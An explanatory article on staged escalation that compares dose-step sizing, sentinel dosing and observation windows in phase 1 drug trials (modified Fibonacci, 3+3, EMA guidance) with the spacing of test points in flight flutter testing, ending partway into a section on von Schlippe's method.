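# Step size, dosing intervals and waiting for delayed effects in staged escalation

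## Why tests of unknown hazards go in steps with pauses

Staged escalation means raising an exposure in steps and observing the effects of each step before taking the next. The exposure can be the dose of a drug, the speed of an aircraft, the capability of an AI model or the number of people who use the model. AI developers call it staged release when they make a model available in steps, by model size, features or number of users. Most of the vocabulary comes from drug trials and flight tests.

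In each case, some level above the present one would injure people or break a wing, and nobody knows which. Pharmacologists narrow the range by dosing animals and testing human cells in the laboratory. Aircraft engineers do so by calculating how the structure will behave, shaking it on the ground and testing scale models in wind tunnels. These predictions can be wrong, so testers must also take direct measurements, which means approaching the dangerous level. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), which covers first trials in people, warns that a close match between the animal and human versions of a drug's target does not guarantee the same effect, and that animal tests become harder to interpret the more specifically a drug acts on humans. Kehoe's *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (1995) explains that aircraft tests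 remain hazardous because the crew must fly close to the speed at which the structure becomes unstable before anyone can detect that it is about to.

### A drug trial in outline

A first-in-human trial gives a new drug to people for the first time. These early safety trials typically enrol 20 to 100 participants, according to *Trained Immunity*, a guide to drug development. To set the starting dose, toxicologists look for the highest exposure that caused no observed harm in animals and work out the human equivalent. They also estimate the smallest dose likely to have any biological effect in a person. The European Medicines Agency wants healthy volunteers to start below the dose at which the drug should begin to work, unless the company running the trial can make a strong case for a higher one. Trial designers usually reduce the dose further by a safety factor.

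From there the dose rises with each cohort, a group of participants who share a dose level. In the single ascending dose (SAD) part, each participant receives one dose. In the multiple ascending dose (MAD) part, each receives repeated doses over days, and the dose again rises with each cohort. *Phase 1 safety, tolerability, pharmacokinetics and pharmacodynamic results of KCL‐286*, for example, describes a trial with eight SAD cohorts and five MAD cohorts that took the drug daily for a week. Repeated doses can accumulate in the body, so the European Medicines Agency asks that the single doses normally cover the blood levels expected in the MAD part before that part begins.

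*Phase I dose-ascending, safety, and pharmacokinetics study of APC148* (Bolstad, Hovland and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of single infusions of a drug meant to restore the power of antibiotics against resistant bacteria. The team split 46 healthy participants into six cohorts and gave some in each a placebo. The dose rose with each cohort, from 50 mg to 150, 300, 450, 650 and 760 mg. A safety committee reviewed each cohort before the next began. At 650 mg, one participant came near the highest exposure the team had estimated for the trial, so the team made the last step smaller. All side effects were mild.

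Healthy volunteers get no medical benefit from the drug, and trials in them stop well below the highest dose a body can tolerate. The European Medicines Agency asks for a maximum exposure set in advance and for rules that halt dosing. At a minimum, dosing must stop if the drug may have caused one serious reaction, or two severe but non-serious reactions in the same cohort.

Cancer trials work differently. Many of the older drugs kill dividing cells, tumour or not, so their designers expect harm, and the participants are usually patients with few other treatments left. Here the trial goes looking for the limit. The protocol defines a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), a side effect severe enough to count against raising the dose. In *A phase I study of bendamustine hydrochloride*, a chemotherapy trial, the list included most severe side effects outside the blood, and white-cell or platelet counts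 that stayed below a set level for more than 14 days. The maximum tolerated dose (MTD) is the highest dose whose rate of DLTs stays within the limit that the trial has set. Lee (2023), in *A flexible dose-response modeling framework based on continuous toxicity outcomes*, puts this formally. Within the range of doses under study,

MTD = the largest dose x for which P(DLT at dose x) ≤ θ,

where θ is the acceptable rate. Lee recommends θ = 0.01 for a wholly new drug and reports values from 0.1 to 0.4 for drugs with some history of use. *A new pragmatic design for dose escalation in phase 1 clinical trials* gives 30% as a common setting. At 30%, a trial that hits its target exactly has found the dose at which about three patients in ten suffer a DLT. The European Medicines Agency considers a design of this kind inappropriate for healthy volunteers.

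### A flight test in outline

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads at which testers have shown it is safe to fly. A new aircraft starts with a small envelope, and the test team enlarges it one test point at a time. A test point is a planned flight condition, such as a particular speed and altitude, at which the pilot flies a manoeuvre while instruments record data.

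One hazard the team is testing for is flutter, a self-reinforcing vibration of the structure in the airflow. Every wing and tail has natural frequencies at which it vibrates after a knock. At ordinary speeds the vibration dies away, and the rate at which it does so is called the damping. As speed changes, the air can begin to add energy to the vibration faster than the structure and the airflow remove it. Damping then falls to zero and flutter begins, which can destroy the aircraft within seconds.

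The German engineer von Schlippe ran the first formal flutter test in 1935. Before then, according to Kehoe, crews flew to maximum speed to see whether the aircraft held together. Von Schlippe vibrated the structure at a series of rising speeds and plotted the size of the response. The response rose sharply near flutter, so he could estimate the flutter speed from tests at lower speeds. Later tests used the same principle with better equipment. The pilot holds the aircraft steady at a test point while a small vane, a moving weight or a sudden control input excites the structure. Engineers calculate the damping from recorded vibrations and extrapolate the trend to the next planned speed before clearing the pilot to fly at it.

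Hashii and Thompson's *Best Practices for Training the Structures Flight Test Engineer* describes the control room's two safety jobs as keeping the aircraft inside its test limits and predicting, as the data arrive, how it will behave at the next test point. The paper also suggests longer planned halts, called "stop and consider" points, for the team to discuss what it has learned. Its example is a halt between flying at 80% and at 100% of the structure's design load limit.

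### What the planner has to set

A plan for staged escalation fixes how far to go each time and how long to wait, and the waiting comes in two forms.

The step ratio is the new level divided by the previous one, so a ratio of 1.33 is a 33% increase. Bolstad and colleagues began with a ratio of 3 and ended with about 1.17.

The stagger interval is the time between dosing one participant or small group and dosing the next. It matters most at the start of a cohort, where testers commonly use sentinel dosing, which means treating one person (or one on the drug and one on placebo) before the rest.

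The observation window is the period after an exposure in which testers count effects before they make the next decision.

*Safety, Tolerability, Pharmacokinetics, and Pharmacodynamics of the CGRP Binding Monoclonal Antibody LY2951742* describes a trial in healthy men that raised the antibody dose in steps, with pauses within and between them. The doses were 1, 5, 25, 75, 200 and 600 mg, each about 2.7 to 5 times the one before. At each level, the staff dosed two sentinel participants and waited at least 48 hours before treating the other seven men. The next step came only after at least eight days and a review of the whole cohort's safety data.

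A hypothetical drug shows how each setting can make a plan fail by itself. Below 40 mg, the drug has no noticeable effect. From 40 mg to just under 60 mg, everyone who takes it gets a fever that begins twelve hours after the dose and then passes. At 60 mg and above, the fever comes with organ failure. The testers, who know none of this, start at 15 mg with eight people in each cohort.

Suppose a drug causes fever from 40 mg and becomes dangerous at 60 mg. If a trial doubles the dose each time, the levels are 15, 30 and 60 mg. Nobody has a fever at 30 mg, and the next cohort receives a dangerous dose. With a step ratio of 1.33, the levels would be about 15, 20, 27, 35 and 47 mg, and the investigators would see fever at 47 mg before reaching the dangerous range. The warning zone from 40 to 60 mg spans a ratio of 1.5, so a trial that starts below it and keeps raising the dose by a ratio of 1.5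 or less will test at least one dose in the zone. A planner who knew the width of the zone could choose the step size directly, but in practice the planner has to guess the width from animal data and the cohorts so far.

If the trial keeps the small steps but doses all eight people at 47 mg in one morning, all eight have fevers by night. Dosing one person first, as a sentinel, and waiting a day would give the same warning and spare the other seven. The harm is far greater when a drug's first sign of trouble is worse than a fever, as it was in a London antibody trial in 2006.

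In the final case, the small steps and one-day stagger stay the same, but the fever takes ten days to appear instead of twelve hours. The sentinel receives 47 mg on day 0, and the other seven people receive it on day 1. The testers watch for seven days after the last dose, see no fever by day 8, and take the dose to be safe. They give the next sentinel 62 mg that day and the rest of that cohort the same dose on day 9. The first fever in the 47 mg cohort appears on day 10, after all eight people in the 62 mg cohort have taken a dose that will damage their organs. If the testers had watched for 14 days, they would have seen the fever before raising the dose, with no change to the steps or the stagger.

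Real planners have more information than these testers. The European Medicines Agency says the size of a step should depend on how steeply harm rises with exposure and how uncertain that relationship is. It also considers how reliably staff can notice an effect before it becomes serious or irreversible. Some drugs saturate the body's means of clearing them, after which a modest rise in dose produces a much larger rise in blood level. The agency advises smaller steps where there is evidence of this.

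### Where the waiting time goes

The ten-day fever had a long latency, which is the time from an exposure to the onset of its effect. Detection lag is the time from that onset until somebody notices the effect and traces it to its cause. Patients can feel a fever, but early liver damage may show only in a blood test. If the clinic draws blood once a week and the damage begins the day after a sample, nobody can detect it for six days, and a doctor may then attribute it to a virus or alcohol. More frequent sampling shortens the detection lag but not the latency.

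Measurements also take time to analyse before anyone can use them. Kehoe recounts that in the 1930s and 1940s engineers usually worked out an aircraft's damping by hand between flights, although the vibration had lasted only moments. Computers later produced the answer while the aircraft was still in the air. The same problem occurs in drug trials, where samples have to be analysed in a laboratory. When Bolstad and colleagues reached 450 mg, several urine samples contained more of the drug than their assay could measure, and they had to develop another method.

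A review can consider only effects whose latency, detection lag and analysis time add up to less than the time since the dose. Some protocols define harm partly by how long an effect lasts. In the bendamustine trial, a low platelet count could count as a DLT if it lasted more than 14 days, so reviewers could not have recognised it after one week. The investigators opened the next dose level only after three patients had completed a 21-day cycle.

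A plan can also allow for effects that appear after the review. The European Medicines Agency describes a trial that requires 48 hours of safety data before each step, but in which a significant event occurs on day seven. The agency asks reviewers to re-examine all earlier cohorts each time they decide on a step, so that such an event can inform the next decision, though this doesn't protect people who received the higher dose in the meantime.

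### Two assumptions behind every ladder

Staged escalation assumes that harm grows with exposure. If it does, a safe result at one level means that every lower level should be safe too, and harm at one level is a reason to go no higher. Lee states this as the basic principle behind trials of cell-killing cancer drugs: the probability of a toxic response rises with the dose. The principle is hard to dispute for those drugs, but it can fail for aircraft. Certain combinations of weapons and fuel tanks under the wings of the F-16, F-18 and F-111 set off a sustained vibration of limited size, and flight tests showed that it could grow or shrink as speed and load changed. A team testing such an aircraft would be wrong to assume that the vibration only gets worse with speed.

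The other assumption is that a milder effect will appear below the lethal level, early and clearly enough for testers to act on it. Even if harm grows steadily with dose, testers get no warning if the first detectable sign is already an injury. In 2016, a volunteer died in a drug trial in Rennes, although the trial's lower doses had raised no alarm.

Kehoe reports a flight test of a KC-135 tanker fitted with winglets in which damping fell gradually as speed rose, and the engineers stopped in time. In another test, of an F-16 with a heavy load under its wings, a straight line through the damping data closely predicted the onset of vibration. But an aircraft can also lose stability within a few knots, and Kehoe doubts that the usual methods would catch a sudden loss of damping between two test points.

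Even where a warning sign exists, testers can miss it if the test doesn't trigger it. In one flight test in the 1950s, the pilot shook the tail fin by kicking the rudder, and nothing happened. Small rockets later set off flutter in the same structure 5 knots slower. The aircraft had already flown faster than its flutter speed, and the earlier data had made that look safe.

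## How dose steps are sized: the modified Fibonacci scheme and its rivals

The best-known way to size dose steps in a cancer trial is the modified Fibonacci scheme. The second dose is 100% higher than the first, and the third is 67% higher than the second. The next two increases are 50% and 40%, and every increase after that is 33%. From a starting dose of 1 mg, the first seven levels are 1, 2, 3.3, 5, 7, 9.3 and 12.4 mg.

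The steps are largest at the start because designers expect to begin well below the MTD. As Rubinstein and Simon explain in *Phase I Clinical Trial Design*, toxicologists find the dose that kills 10% of mice and scale it by body surface to roughly predict the human MTD. The trial starts at a tenth of that dose, or lower if dogs turn out to be more sensitive, and then has to climb about tenfold. Five steps of the scheme reach 9.3 times the starting dose and six reach 12.4 times, in line with Rubinstein and Simon's estimate of five or six steps.

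They add that the prediction often fails. If the true MTD is 50 times the starting dose, the trial needs 11 steps. If the true MTD is only 1.5 times the starting dose, the first doubling exceeds it.

The scheme sets only the doses. A separate rule, traditionally the one called 3+3, sets how many patients receive each dose and when the trial moves up. Three patients take the dose. If none has a DLT, the next three take the next higher dose. If one has a DLT, three more patients take the same dose, and the trial moves up only if all three are free of DLTs. Two or more DLTs at a level end the escalation, and the level below becomes the MTD once six patients have taken it with no more than one DLT. According to *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, 96.7% of the phase 1 cancer trials published in 2007 and 2008 used 3+3.

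### Where the name comes from

In the true Fibonacci sequence, each number is the sum of the two before it: 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21. The ratio between neighbours settles at about 1.618, so a trial that followed the sequence would keep raising the dose by about 62% at each step. The modified scheme stays close to the sequence for the first five levels, reaching 7 mg at the fifth instead of 8 mg. It then rises more slowly, reaching 12.4 mg at the seventh level instead of 21 mg.

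The modified levels fit the triangular numbers better than the Fibonacci sequence, though this may be a coincidence. Multiplied by three, the first six levels are 3, 6, 10, 15, 21 and 28, with gaps of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 between them.

Rubinstein and Simon credit the shrinking steps to Marvin Schneiderman, a statistician at the US National Cancer Institute, but the method he described in the 1960s differed from the present one. In *Mouse to Man*, he first considered an earlier suggestion to add a fixed amount to the starting dose, then twice that amount, then four times, then eight. If the starting dose and the fixed amount were both 10 mg, the doses would be 10, 20, 30, 50 and 90 mg. Many physicians felt that these widening steps carried too much risk of reaching a very toxic dose.

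He preferred an idea he took from the mathematician Richard Bellman. The planner chooses a lowest dose, a highest dose and a number of steps, then sizes the steps in proportion to the Fibonacci numbers in reverse order. For five steps the proportions are 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1, so a range of 10 to 130 mg gives doses of 10, 60, 90, 110, 120 and 130 mg. The steps shrink in milligrams, whereas in the modern scheme they grow in milligrams and shrink only as percentages. The first step can also be very large, a sixfold increase in this example.

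Schneiderman also saw that if patients reach the highest dose without toxicity, the planner has to set a new maximum, and a new reversed series would start with a big jump right after the smallest steps. The planner could instead keep increasing the dose by the last small step, but that would lose the method's efficiency. Schneiderman knew of no guide for choosing the number of steps and had seen no published account of anyone using the method to find a dose.

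### What trials did under the name

Penel and Kramar (2012), in *What does a modified-Fibonacci dose-escalation actually correspond to?*, compared the scheme with the doses trials gave. They collected single-drug cancer trials published in five journals between 1997 and 2008. They report in the abstract that 81 of 198 trials used the scheme, but in the results section that 92 of 197 did. The figures below are for the 81 trials, whose doses they tabulated. The last column gives the lowest and highest dose at each level as a multiple of the trial's starting dose.

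| Dose level | Trials that reached it | Step ratio in the scheme | Median step ratio in the trials | Range of doses (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.8 to 10 |
| 3 | 77 | 1.67 | 1.50 | 0.8 to 3.3 |
| 4 | 67 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 0.97 to 10 |
| 5 | 58 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.2 to 33 |
| 6 | 43 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.9 to 56 |
| 7 | 32 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.9 to 80 |
| 8 | 19 | 1.33 | 1.30 | 6.7 to 128 |
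| 9 | 13 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 13 to 256 |
| 10 | 7 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 18 to 512 |
| 11 | 5 | 1.33 | 1.24 | 24 to 1,024 |
| 12 | 3 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 36 to 2,048 |

The typical trial was a little more cautious than the scheme, with dose increases falling to one-third by the fourth level. (Penel and Kramar's own version of the scheme leaves out the 40% step.) But trials varied widely. From the eighth level on, the highest doses exactly match doubling at every step, so at least one trial seems to have used steps that never shrank. In 13 of the 81 trials, at least one increase was well above what the scheme prescribes.

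The extremes need some caution because the paper's figures conflict. The table implies that one trial raised its dose tenfold at the first step, but the abstract gives 2.08 as the largest step ratio. At the third level, the mean dose is higher than the maximum, which is impossible. Such errors would affect the medians less, though the medians for the last few levels come from only a handful of trials.

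Penel and Kramar conclude that authors should drop the term "modified Fibonacci" and list the dose at each level. They cite a 2006 letter by G. A. Omura, who had also written to a cancer journal about the name in 2003. *Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model-Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials* (2025) still applies the term to doses of 10, 20, 30, 45, 60 and 80 mg, whose step ratios are 2, 1.5, 1.5, 1.33 and 1.33. *A Population-Based Clinical Trial of Irinotecan and Carboplatin* uses it to mean treating three patients at a time, which is unrelated to step size.

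### Why the steps should shrink

The case for shrinking steps depends on how the risk of a DLT rises with the dose. Le Tourneau, Lee and Siu (2009), in *Dose Escalation Methods in Phase I Cancer Clinical Trials*, describe the usual assumption for cell-killing drugs, a logistic curve. It is S-shaped: nearly flat at low doses, steep in the middle and flat again near 100%. One convenient version is

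odds of a DLT at dose x = (3/7) × (x/M)^b,

where the odds are the probability of a DLT divided by the probability of none, M is the MTD and b is the steepness. At x = M the odds are 3 to 7, which is a probability of 30%, the common target in cancer trials.

Suppose the MTD is 100 mg and b is 3. Doubling the dose then multiplies the odds by 2³, or 8, and a one-third step multiplies them by about 2.4. These factors are the same at every dose, but the resulting change in probability depends on the starting dose.

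| Present dose | DLT probability now | After a one-third step | After a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | 0.04% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 25 mg | 0.7% | 1.6% | 5% |
| 50 mg | 5% | 11% | 30% |
| 75 mg | 15% | 30% | 59% |
| 100 mg | 30% | 50% | 77% |

Doubling the dose from 10 mg adds about 0.3 dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) per 100 patients. Doubling it from 100 mg adds 47 per 100, and raising it by a third adds 20. Small steps would therefore be almost no safer than large ones at the bottom of the range, but near the top they would harm fewer patients.

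A trial can easily escalate beyond the MTD, because three to six patients provide little information about the true toxicity rate. When the true DLT probability is 30%, a trial using the 3+3 rule has a 49% chance of escalating. On average, 1.5 of the next three patients would then have a DLT if the dose rose by one-third, and 2.3 if it doubled.

When dose steps are very small, differences between patients may also make the effect of the dose hard to separate from the effect of who enrolled. Schneiderman describes a two-stage cancer trial by DeVita and colleagues in which a weekly dose of 90 mg per square metre of body surface, given in the second stage, was less toxic than expected from the 100 mg dose in the first. The investigators suspected that the first stage had enrolled sicker patients.

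The steepness matters as much as the distance from the MTD. With b = 6, a one-third step from the MTD raises the DLT probability from 30% to 71%, and a doubling raises it to 96%. With b = 1.5, the same steps lead to 40% and 55%. A planner who wants the probability to stay at or below 50% after one step too many can solve for the largest acceptable step ratio:

largest step ratio = (7/3)^(1/b).

This comes to 1.76 for b = 1.5, 1.33 for b = 3 and 1.15 for b = 6. The scheme's final increase of one third is therefore about right for a moderately steep curve (b = 3) and too large for a steeper one (b = 6).

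The calculation supports small steps near the MTD, but the scheme uses the number of steps already taken as a stand-in for how near the MTD is. A trial that starts much too low therefore slows to one-third steps while it is still far from any dangerous dose, and a trial that starts too high takes its biggest step when it is already close to the MTD. For example, with b = 3 and an MTD at 1.5 times the starting dose, the first step raises the DLT probability from 11% to 50%.

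Schneiderman had a related complaint about starting doses. The fractions in use, such as a tenth or a third of the dose animals tolerated, came from experience and relied on unstated assumptions about the slope of the curve. He wanted investigators to state the slope they were assuming, so that they could choose another fraction for a drug that behaved differently.

### Fixed amounts, fixed ratios and mixtures

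The simplest alternatives add a fixed number of milligrams to the dose at each step (an arithmetic sequence) or multiply it by a fixed ratio (a geometric one). The table shows how many steps each rule takes, starting from 10 mg, to reach or pass two possible MTDs.

| Rule | First six levels (mg) | Steps to 100 mg | Steps to 1,000 mg | Step ratio near 1,000 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 10 mg | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 9 | 99 | 1.01 |
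| Modified Fibonacci | 10, 20, 33, 50, 70, 93 | 6 | 14 | 1.33 |
| Add 40% | 10, 14, 20, 27, 38, 54 | 7 | 14 | 1.40 |
| True Fibonacci | 10, 20, 30, 50, 80, 130 | 5 | 10 | 1.62 |
| Double | 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 | 4 | 7 | 2.00 |

Adding a fixed amount at each step makes the percentage increases shrink as the dose rises, which suits the approach to the MTD if the planner has estimated it well. If the estimate is ten times too low, the trial becomes impractically long. Fixed amounts therefore suit short dose ranges and familiar drugs. *TRUE-1*, a trial plan for a repurposed drug against snakebite, gives healthy Kenyan adults single oral doses of 300, 900, 1,200 and 1,500 mg. After the first increase, each step adds 300 mg. The safety monitoring board can order smaller steps or repeat a level, and nobody may take more than 1,500 mg without new approval.

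A fixed ratio works better when the guess is bad, because the number of steps grows slowly as the MTD gets further from the starting dose. Its weakness is that the last step is proportionally as large as the first. Simon and colleagues, who compared trial designs by computer simulation, chose fixed 40% steps for their standard design because they saw no real justification for the Fibonacci pattern. They appear to have lost little by this, since the table shows that a trial needs about as many 40% steps as modified Fibonacci steps to cover the same range. The 40% rule avoids the early doubling but has slightly larger steps later.

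Step size also limits how precisely a trial can estimate the MTD, because it can recommend only a dose it has tested. Suppose the true MTD is 150 mg. A trial that doubles from 10 mg tests 80 and 160 mg, so it can recommend at most 80 mg, about half of what patients could tolerate. Under the modified Fibonacci scheme, it could recommend 124 mg. *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* notes that more levels within the range of interest may allow a more accurate estimate.

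Many planners combine these rules. In *A first-in-human Phase I dose-escalation trial of the novel therapeutic peptide, ALM201*, the protocol capped every increase at 100%. The investigators doubled the dose at each step from 10 mg to 160 mg, then went to 200 and 300 mg. Accelerated titration designs use large steps and one patient per level until the first signs of toxicity appear, then switch automatically to smaller steps. In some statistical designs, including versions of the continual reassessment method, investigators update an estimated toxicity curve as results arrive and use it to choose the next dose. Penel and Kramar note that such a design may still cap the increase at a doubling, so that a badly wrong estimate can't produce a very large increase.

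These methods address the modified Fibonacci scheme's main weakness, that its steps shrink regardless of what happens to the patients. Penel and Kramar call the scheme rudimentary, but they explain that it lasted because patients, investigators and ethics committees can understand it and nobody needs to run a statistical model between cohorts.

### What European regulators require of an increment

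In its 2017 guideline, the European Medicines Agency asks companies running trials to state in the protocol the largest fold increase in dose or exposure between consecutive cohorts and the maximum number of cohorts. The guideline sets no standard dose sequence and no numerical limit on a step. For each planned dose level, the company should estimate the exposure participants will reach, the harm that might follow and, where feasible, the drug's intended effect.

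Two of the agency's criteria for step size, steepness and uncertainty, fit the formula above. A planner who believes b is 3 but can't rule out 6 has a reason to take 15% steps near the MTD instead of 33% steps. The same arithmetic works in healthy volunteers for a milder effect that the planner wants to keep rare.

The formula does not account for the agency's criterion of timely detection, because it treats all DLTs alike. A drop in white blood cells that daily tests detect and that recovers within a week may justify a larger step than liver damage that tests detect only once it is permanent, even if the risk of both rises with dose at the same rate.

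The agency also considers exposure, meaning how much drug gets into the body and how long it stays there, more informative than the dose itself. The two diverge when clearance saturates. For a drug given continuously and cleared by a single saturable enzyme, the standard formula for the steady blood level is

C = K × R / (V − R),

where R is the daily dose, V is the most the body can clear in a day and K is a constant of the drug. Take V = 100 mg. Raising the daily dose by a third, from 50 to 67 mg, doubles the blood level. Raising it by another third, to 89 mg, quadruples the level again. One more such step would exceed what the body can clear, and the drug would go on accumulating for as long as the patient took it. A planner who looked only at the dose would see three equal steps. The agency's advice to take smaller steps with such drugs applies particularly to the later cohorts.

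Blood levels can instead stop rising as the dose increases, perhaps because the gut can't absorb any more. Investigators may then learn nothing new from a higher dose. The agency asks them to consider this when choosing the next dose and, in the multiple-dose part, when deciding how often to give it.

If the human data differ substantially from what the animal tests or computer models predicted, the agency expects the company to consider adjusting the remaining doses. The protocol should set out the criteria for such changes, and any change outside them needs a substantial amendment, which regulators must approve.

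In practice, dose steps in healthy volunteers are often increases of more than one third. *Safety of healthy subjects in first-in-human multiple-dose studies* pools 12 studies, most of which had three or four dose steps. The largest step multiplied the dose by 2.5, and the highest daily dose in a study was 3 to 10 times the lowest. None of the studies ended early, though participants in one tolerated the top dose poorly. The step from 20 to 50 mg at Rennes, which preceded the volunteer's death, also multiplied the dose by 2.5.

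### Dose optimisation and the return of wide steps

Shrinking steps are used to find the highest tolerable dose, which made sense when researchers assumed that more of a cancer drug meant more benefit. Many newer drugs act on a particular molecule, and Le Tourneau and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that these may work at doses that cause little toxicity. Above a certain dose, more drug may add side effects without adding benefit. The US Food and Drug Administration's cancer centre now runs Project Optimus, which presses developers to look for the best dose instead of the highest tolerable one.

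*Estimands for Early‐Phase Dose Optimization Trials in Oncology* describes a trial of NM21-1480, a compound for advanced solid tumours, that planned eight dose levels from 0.15 to 1,400 mg. Each dose was on average about 3.7 times the one before, whereas the modified Fibonacci scheme would have needed about 30 steps to cover the same range. Of 26 patients, one had a DLT. The drug's biological activity stayed much the same from 24 to 800 mg, so finer steps within that 33-fold range would probably have revealed little about its activity. But the wide steps would have been far more dangerous with a drug whose toxicity rose steeply anywhere in the range, so the good result in 26 patients does not make them a safe default.

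When several doses are tolerable, investigators need more patients at each one to tell which is best. *BE-BOIN*, a 2026 design, adds these patients by backfilling. Once a dose looks safe and shows early signs of activity, extra patients can receive it while escalation continues in other patients. The design also uses the extra patients' results in later decisions about the dose.

Small steps remain common where investigators already know the drugs. *Dalpiciclib plus chidamide in HR + /HER2−advanced breast cancer* (2026) reports a trial that raised the dose of each drug by 25%. At the highest dose combination, one of four patients (25%) had a DLT, and the trial's rule allowed escalation below 26%. But all four had to interrupt treatment within the first two cycles because of side effects, and the investigators took those interruptions into account when they chose the dose.

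The published version of *Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model‐Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials* (October 2025) still describes 3+3 as the mainstream method and attributes this to its simplicity. Most plans also list their doses in advance, so a trial can miss the best dose if it lies between two levels. *A Novel Method for Inserting Dose Levels Mid‐Trial* (2026) presents a way to add levels to drug-combination trials after they have begun. A team could then start with wide steps and test a dose in between once it knows where finer steps are needed.

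## How flight test points are spaced

Speeds in a flutter test rise by much smaller ratios than doses in a drug trial. In April 2001, according to Tech Briefs, NASA mounted a small test wing under an F-15 fighter and flew it at rising speeds until it fluttered. The main test points ran from Mach 0.50 to Mach 0.80 in steps of 0.05, where Mach 1 is the speed of sound. *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods* (Lind, 2003) puts the last usable measurement at Mach 0.82 and the flutter, which destroyed the wing, at Mach 0.83. The step ratio was therefore 1.10 for the first step, 1.07 for the step to Mach 0.80 and about 1.025 for the step to Mach 0.82.

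At 10,000 feet, a step of Mach 0.05 is about 27 knots. Speeds in knots here are equivalent airspeeds, which engineers correct for thin air so that a given speed always corresponds to the same pressure on the wing. That pressure grows with the square of the speed, so a 10% increase in speed (a step ratio of 1.10) raises the pressure by 21%.

Flight testers have to stop a flutter test short of the limit, unlike cancer trial investigators, who expect to exceed their limit by one dose step and then lower the dose.

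### One test point from start to finish

Engineers begin on the ground with a computer model of the structure and airflow that predicts the damping of each vibration at each speed. Staples, a flutter specialist at Textron Aviation, describes how his team checked its model of the Cessna SkyCourier, a turboprop aircraft. Electromagnetic shakers vibrated the parked aircraft while 330 sensors recorded its movements. For the lowest frequencies, the team wanted the model to match the measurements to within about 5%. The model predicted 9.9 cycles per second for one vibration, and the measured value was 9.4. The German aerospace centre DLR (2025) also describes comparing ground measurements with simulation models. A ground test shows whether the model represents the structure well enough for engineers to rely on its predictions, but it can't show that the aircraft is safe at speed because there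 is no airflow.

Once the SkyCourier was steady at a test point, the pilot rapped the controls, which shook the aircraft effectively at frequencies up to about 15 cycles per second. Small vanes with rotating slotted cylinders supplied the higher frequencies. On NASA's test wing, instruments recorded how the wing responded to natural turbulence for 30 seconds. Electrically driven patches on its skin then shook it for another 60 seconds, sweeping through frequencies from 5 to 35 cycles per second.

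Engineers on the ground receive the signals by radio and compare the measured frequency and damping of each vibration with the model's predictions. Staples wants a conservative model, one that predicts less damping than the engineers measure in flight. If the measured damping is lower than predicted, they can't trust the model's predictions for higher speeds. After the engineers extrapolate the damping to the next planned speed, the test director either clears the pilot to fly at that speed or ends the test.

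Kehoe considers accelerating to the next test point the most critical part of the process. The engineers have no new damping figures until the aircraft has settled, so they watch the raw vibration traces and rely on experience. In Staples's tests, the pilots, the engineers on the ground and the crew of an accompanying aircraft could all call for an abort.

High speeds leave less time for each measurement. The SkyCourier had so much drag that it could reach its faster test points only in a descent, and near its maximum dive speed the crew might need a separate dive for each kind of excitation. A step can also turn out larger than planned, because a diving aircraft's Mach number changes abruptly when it enters air at a different temperature. Staples's crews map the temperature layers on the way up so that they don't exceed the planned speed on the way down.

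### Choosing the next speed

Suppose a team is testing an invented aircraft and has measured the damping of its most worrying vibration at four speeds.

| Speed (knots) | Measured damping | Change per 10 knots (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 260 | 5.6% | |
| 300 | 6.0% | +0.1 |
| 330 | 5.1% | −0.3 |
| 350 | 3.9% | −0.6 |

After the third point, a straight line through the two latest measurements reaches zero damping, the predicted onset of flutter, at 500 knots. After the fourth point, which is 20 knots faster, the line through the two latest measurements reaches zero at 415 knots. The predicted flutter speed has dropped by 85 knots because damping falls more steeply as speed increases. A quadratic through the last three points follows this trend better and reaches zero at 391 knots, 41 knots above the aircraft's current speed.

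The measurements also contain errors. If the true damping at 350 knots was 3.4% instead of the measured 3.9%, the same kind of curve reaches zero at 375 knots. Suppose the team will fly to a new point only if even this pessimistic curve predicts at least 2% damping there. The team then can't take another 20-knot step, to 370 knots, because the pessimistic curve predicts 0.8% there, although the original curve predicts 2.2%. It can take a 10-knot step to 360 knots, where the original curve predicts 3.1% and the pessimistic one predicts 2.2%.

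At 360 knots, the team measures 2.6%. The updated curve predicts 1.8% at 365 knots and zero at 374 knots. The team stops because 1.8% is below the limit.

The steps shrank from 40 knots to 30, 20 and 10 because a small error in the damping matters more as the margin shrinks. A difference of half a percentage point at 350 knots grew to 0.9 points at 360 knots and 1.4 points at 370 knots. Low speeds allow wider steps, but measurements there are also less informative about flutter. In the example, the damping rose between 260 and 300 knots. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on small aircraft, *Means of Compliance with Title 14 CFR, Part 23, § 23.629, Flutter* (2004), describes this pattern as typical, with the critical vibration first becoming more stable as speed rises and its damping falling towards zero only later.

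### When the damping collapses

The aircraft in the example gave about 50 knots of warning. FAA guidance describes a steep curve as one on which damping falls by half in 5 to 10 knots. If damping kept falling at that rate, it would reach zero 10 to 20 knots after the decline began. A team taking 27-knot steps could measure healthy damping at one test point and encounter flutter before the next.

Curve fitting can't solve this, because every measurement comes from before the fall. Smaller steps help only if they are short compared with the fall, and the team doesn't know in advance where the fall will begin. *Flight flutter testing using pulse techniques* describes one case in which extrapolating the decay of vibrations predicted flutter and another in which the engineers could make no valid extrapolation.

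Protection against a sudden collapse therefore has to come mainly from calculations made before flight. If these show a steep fall through zero inside or at the edge of the flight envelope, the FAA advises against flight testing.

### Von Schlippe's method and the loss of the Ju 90

In the mid-1930s, German regulations limited an aircraft to 75% of the flutter speed estimated from a ground vibration test. Many aircraft could not meet this limit, so their makers had to prove them free of flutter by flying them at 1.5 times their level-flight speed. In *The Question of Spontaneous Wing Oscillations*, von Schlippe (1936) proposed a less dangerous method that he had developed at the aircraft maker Junkers.

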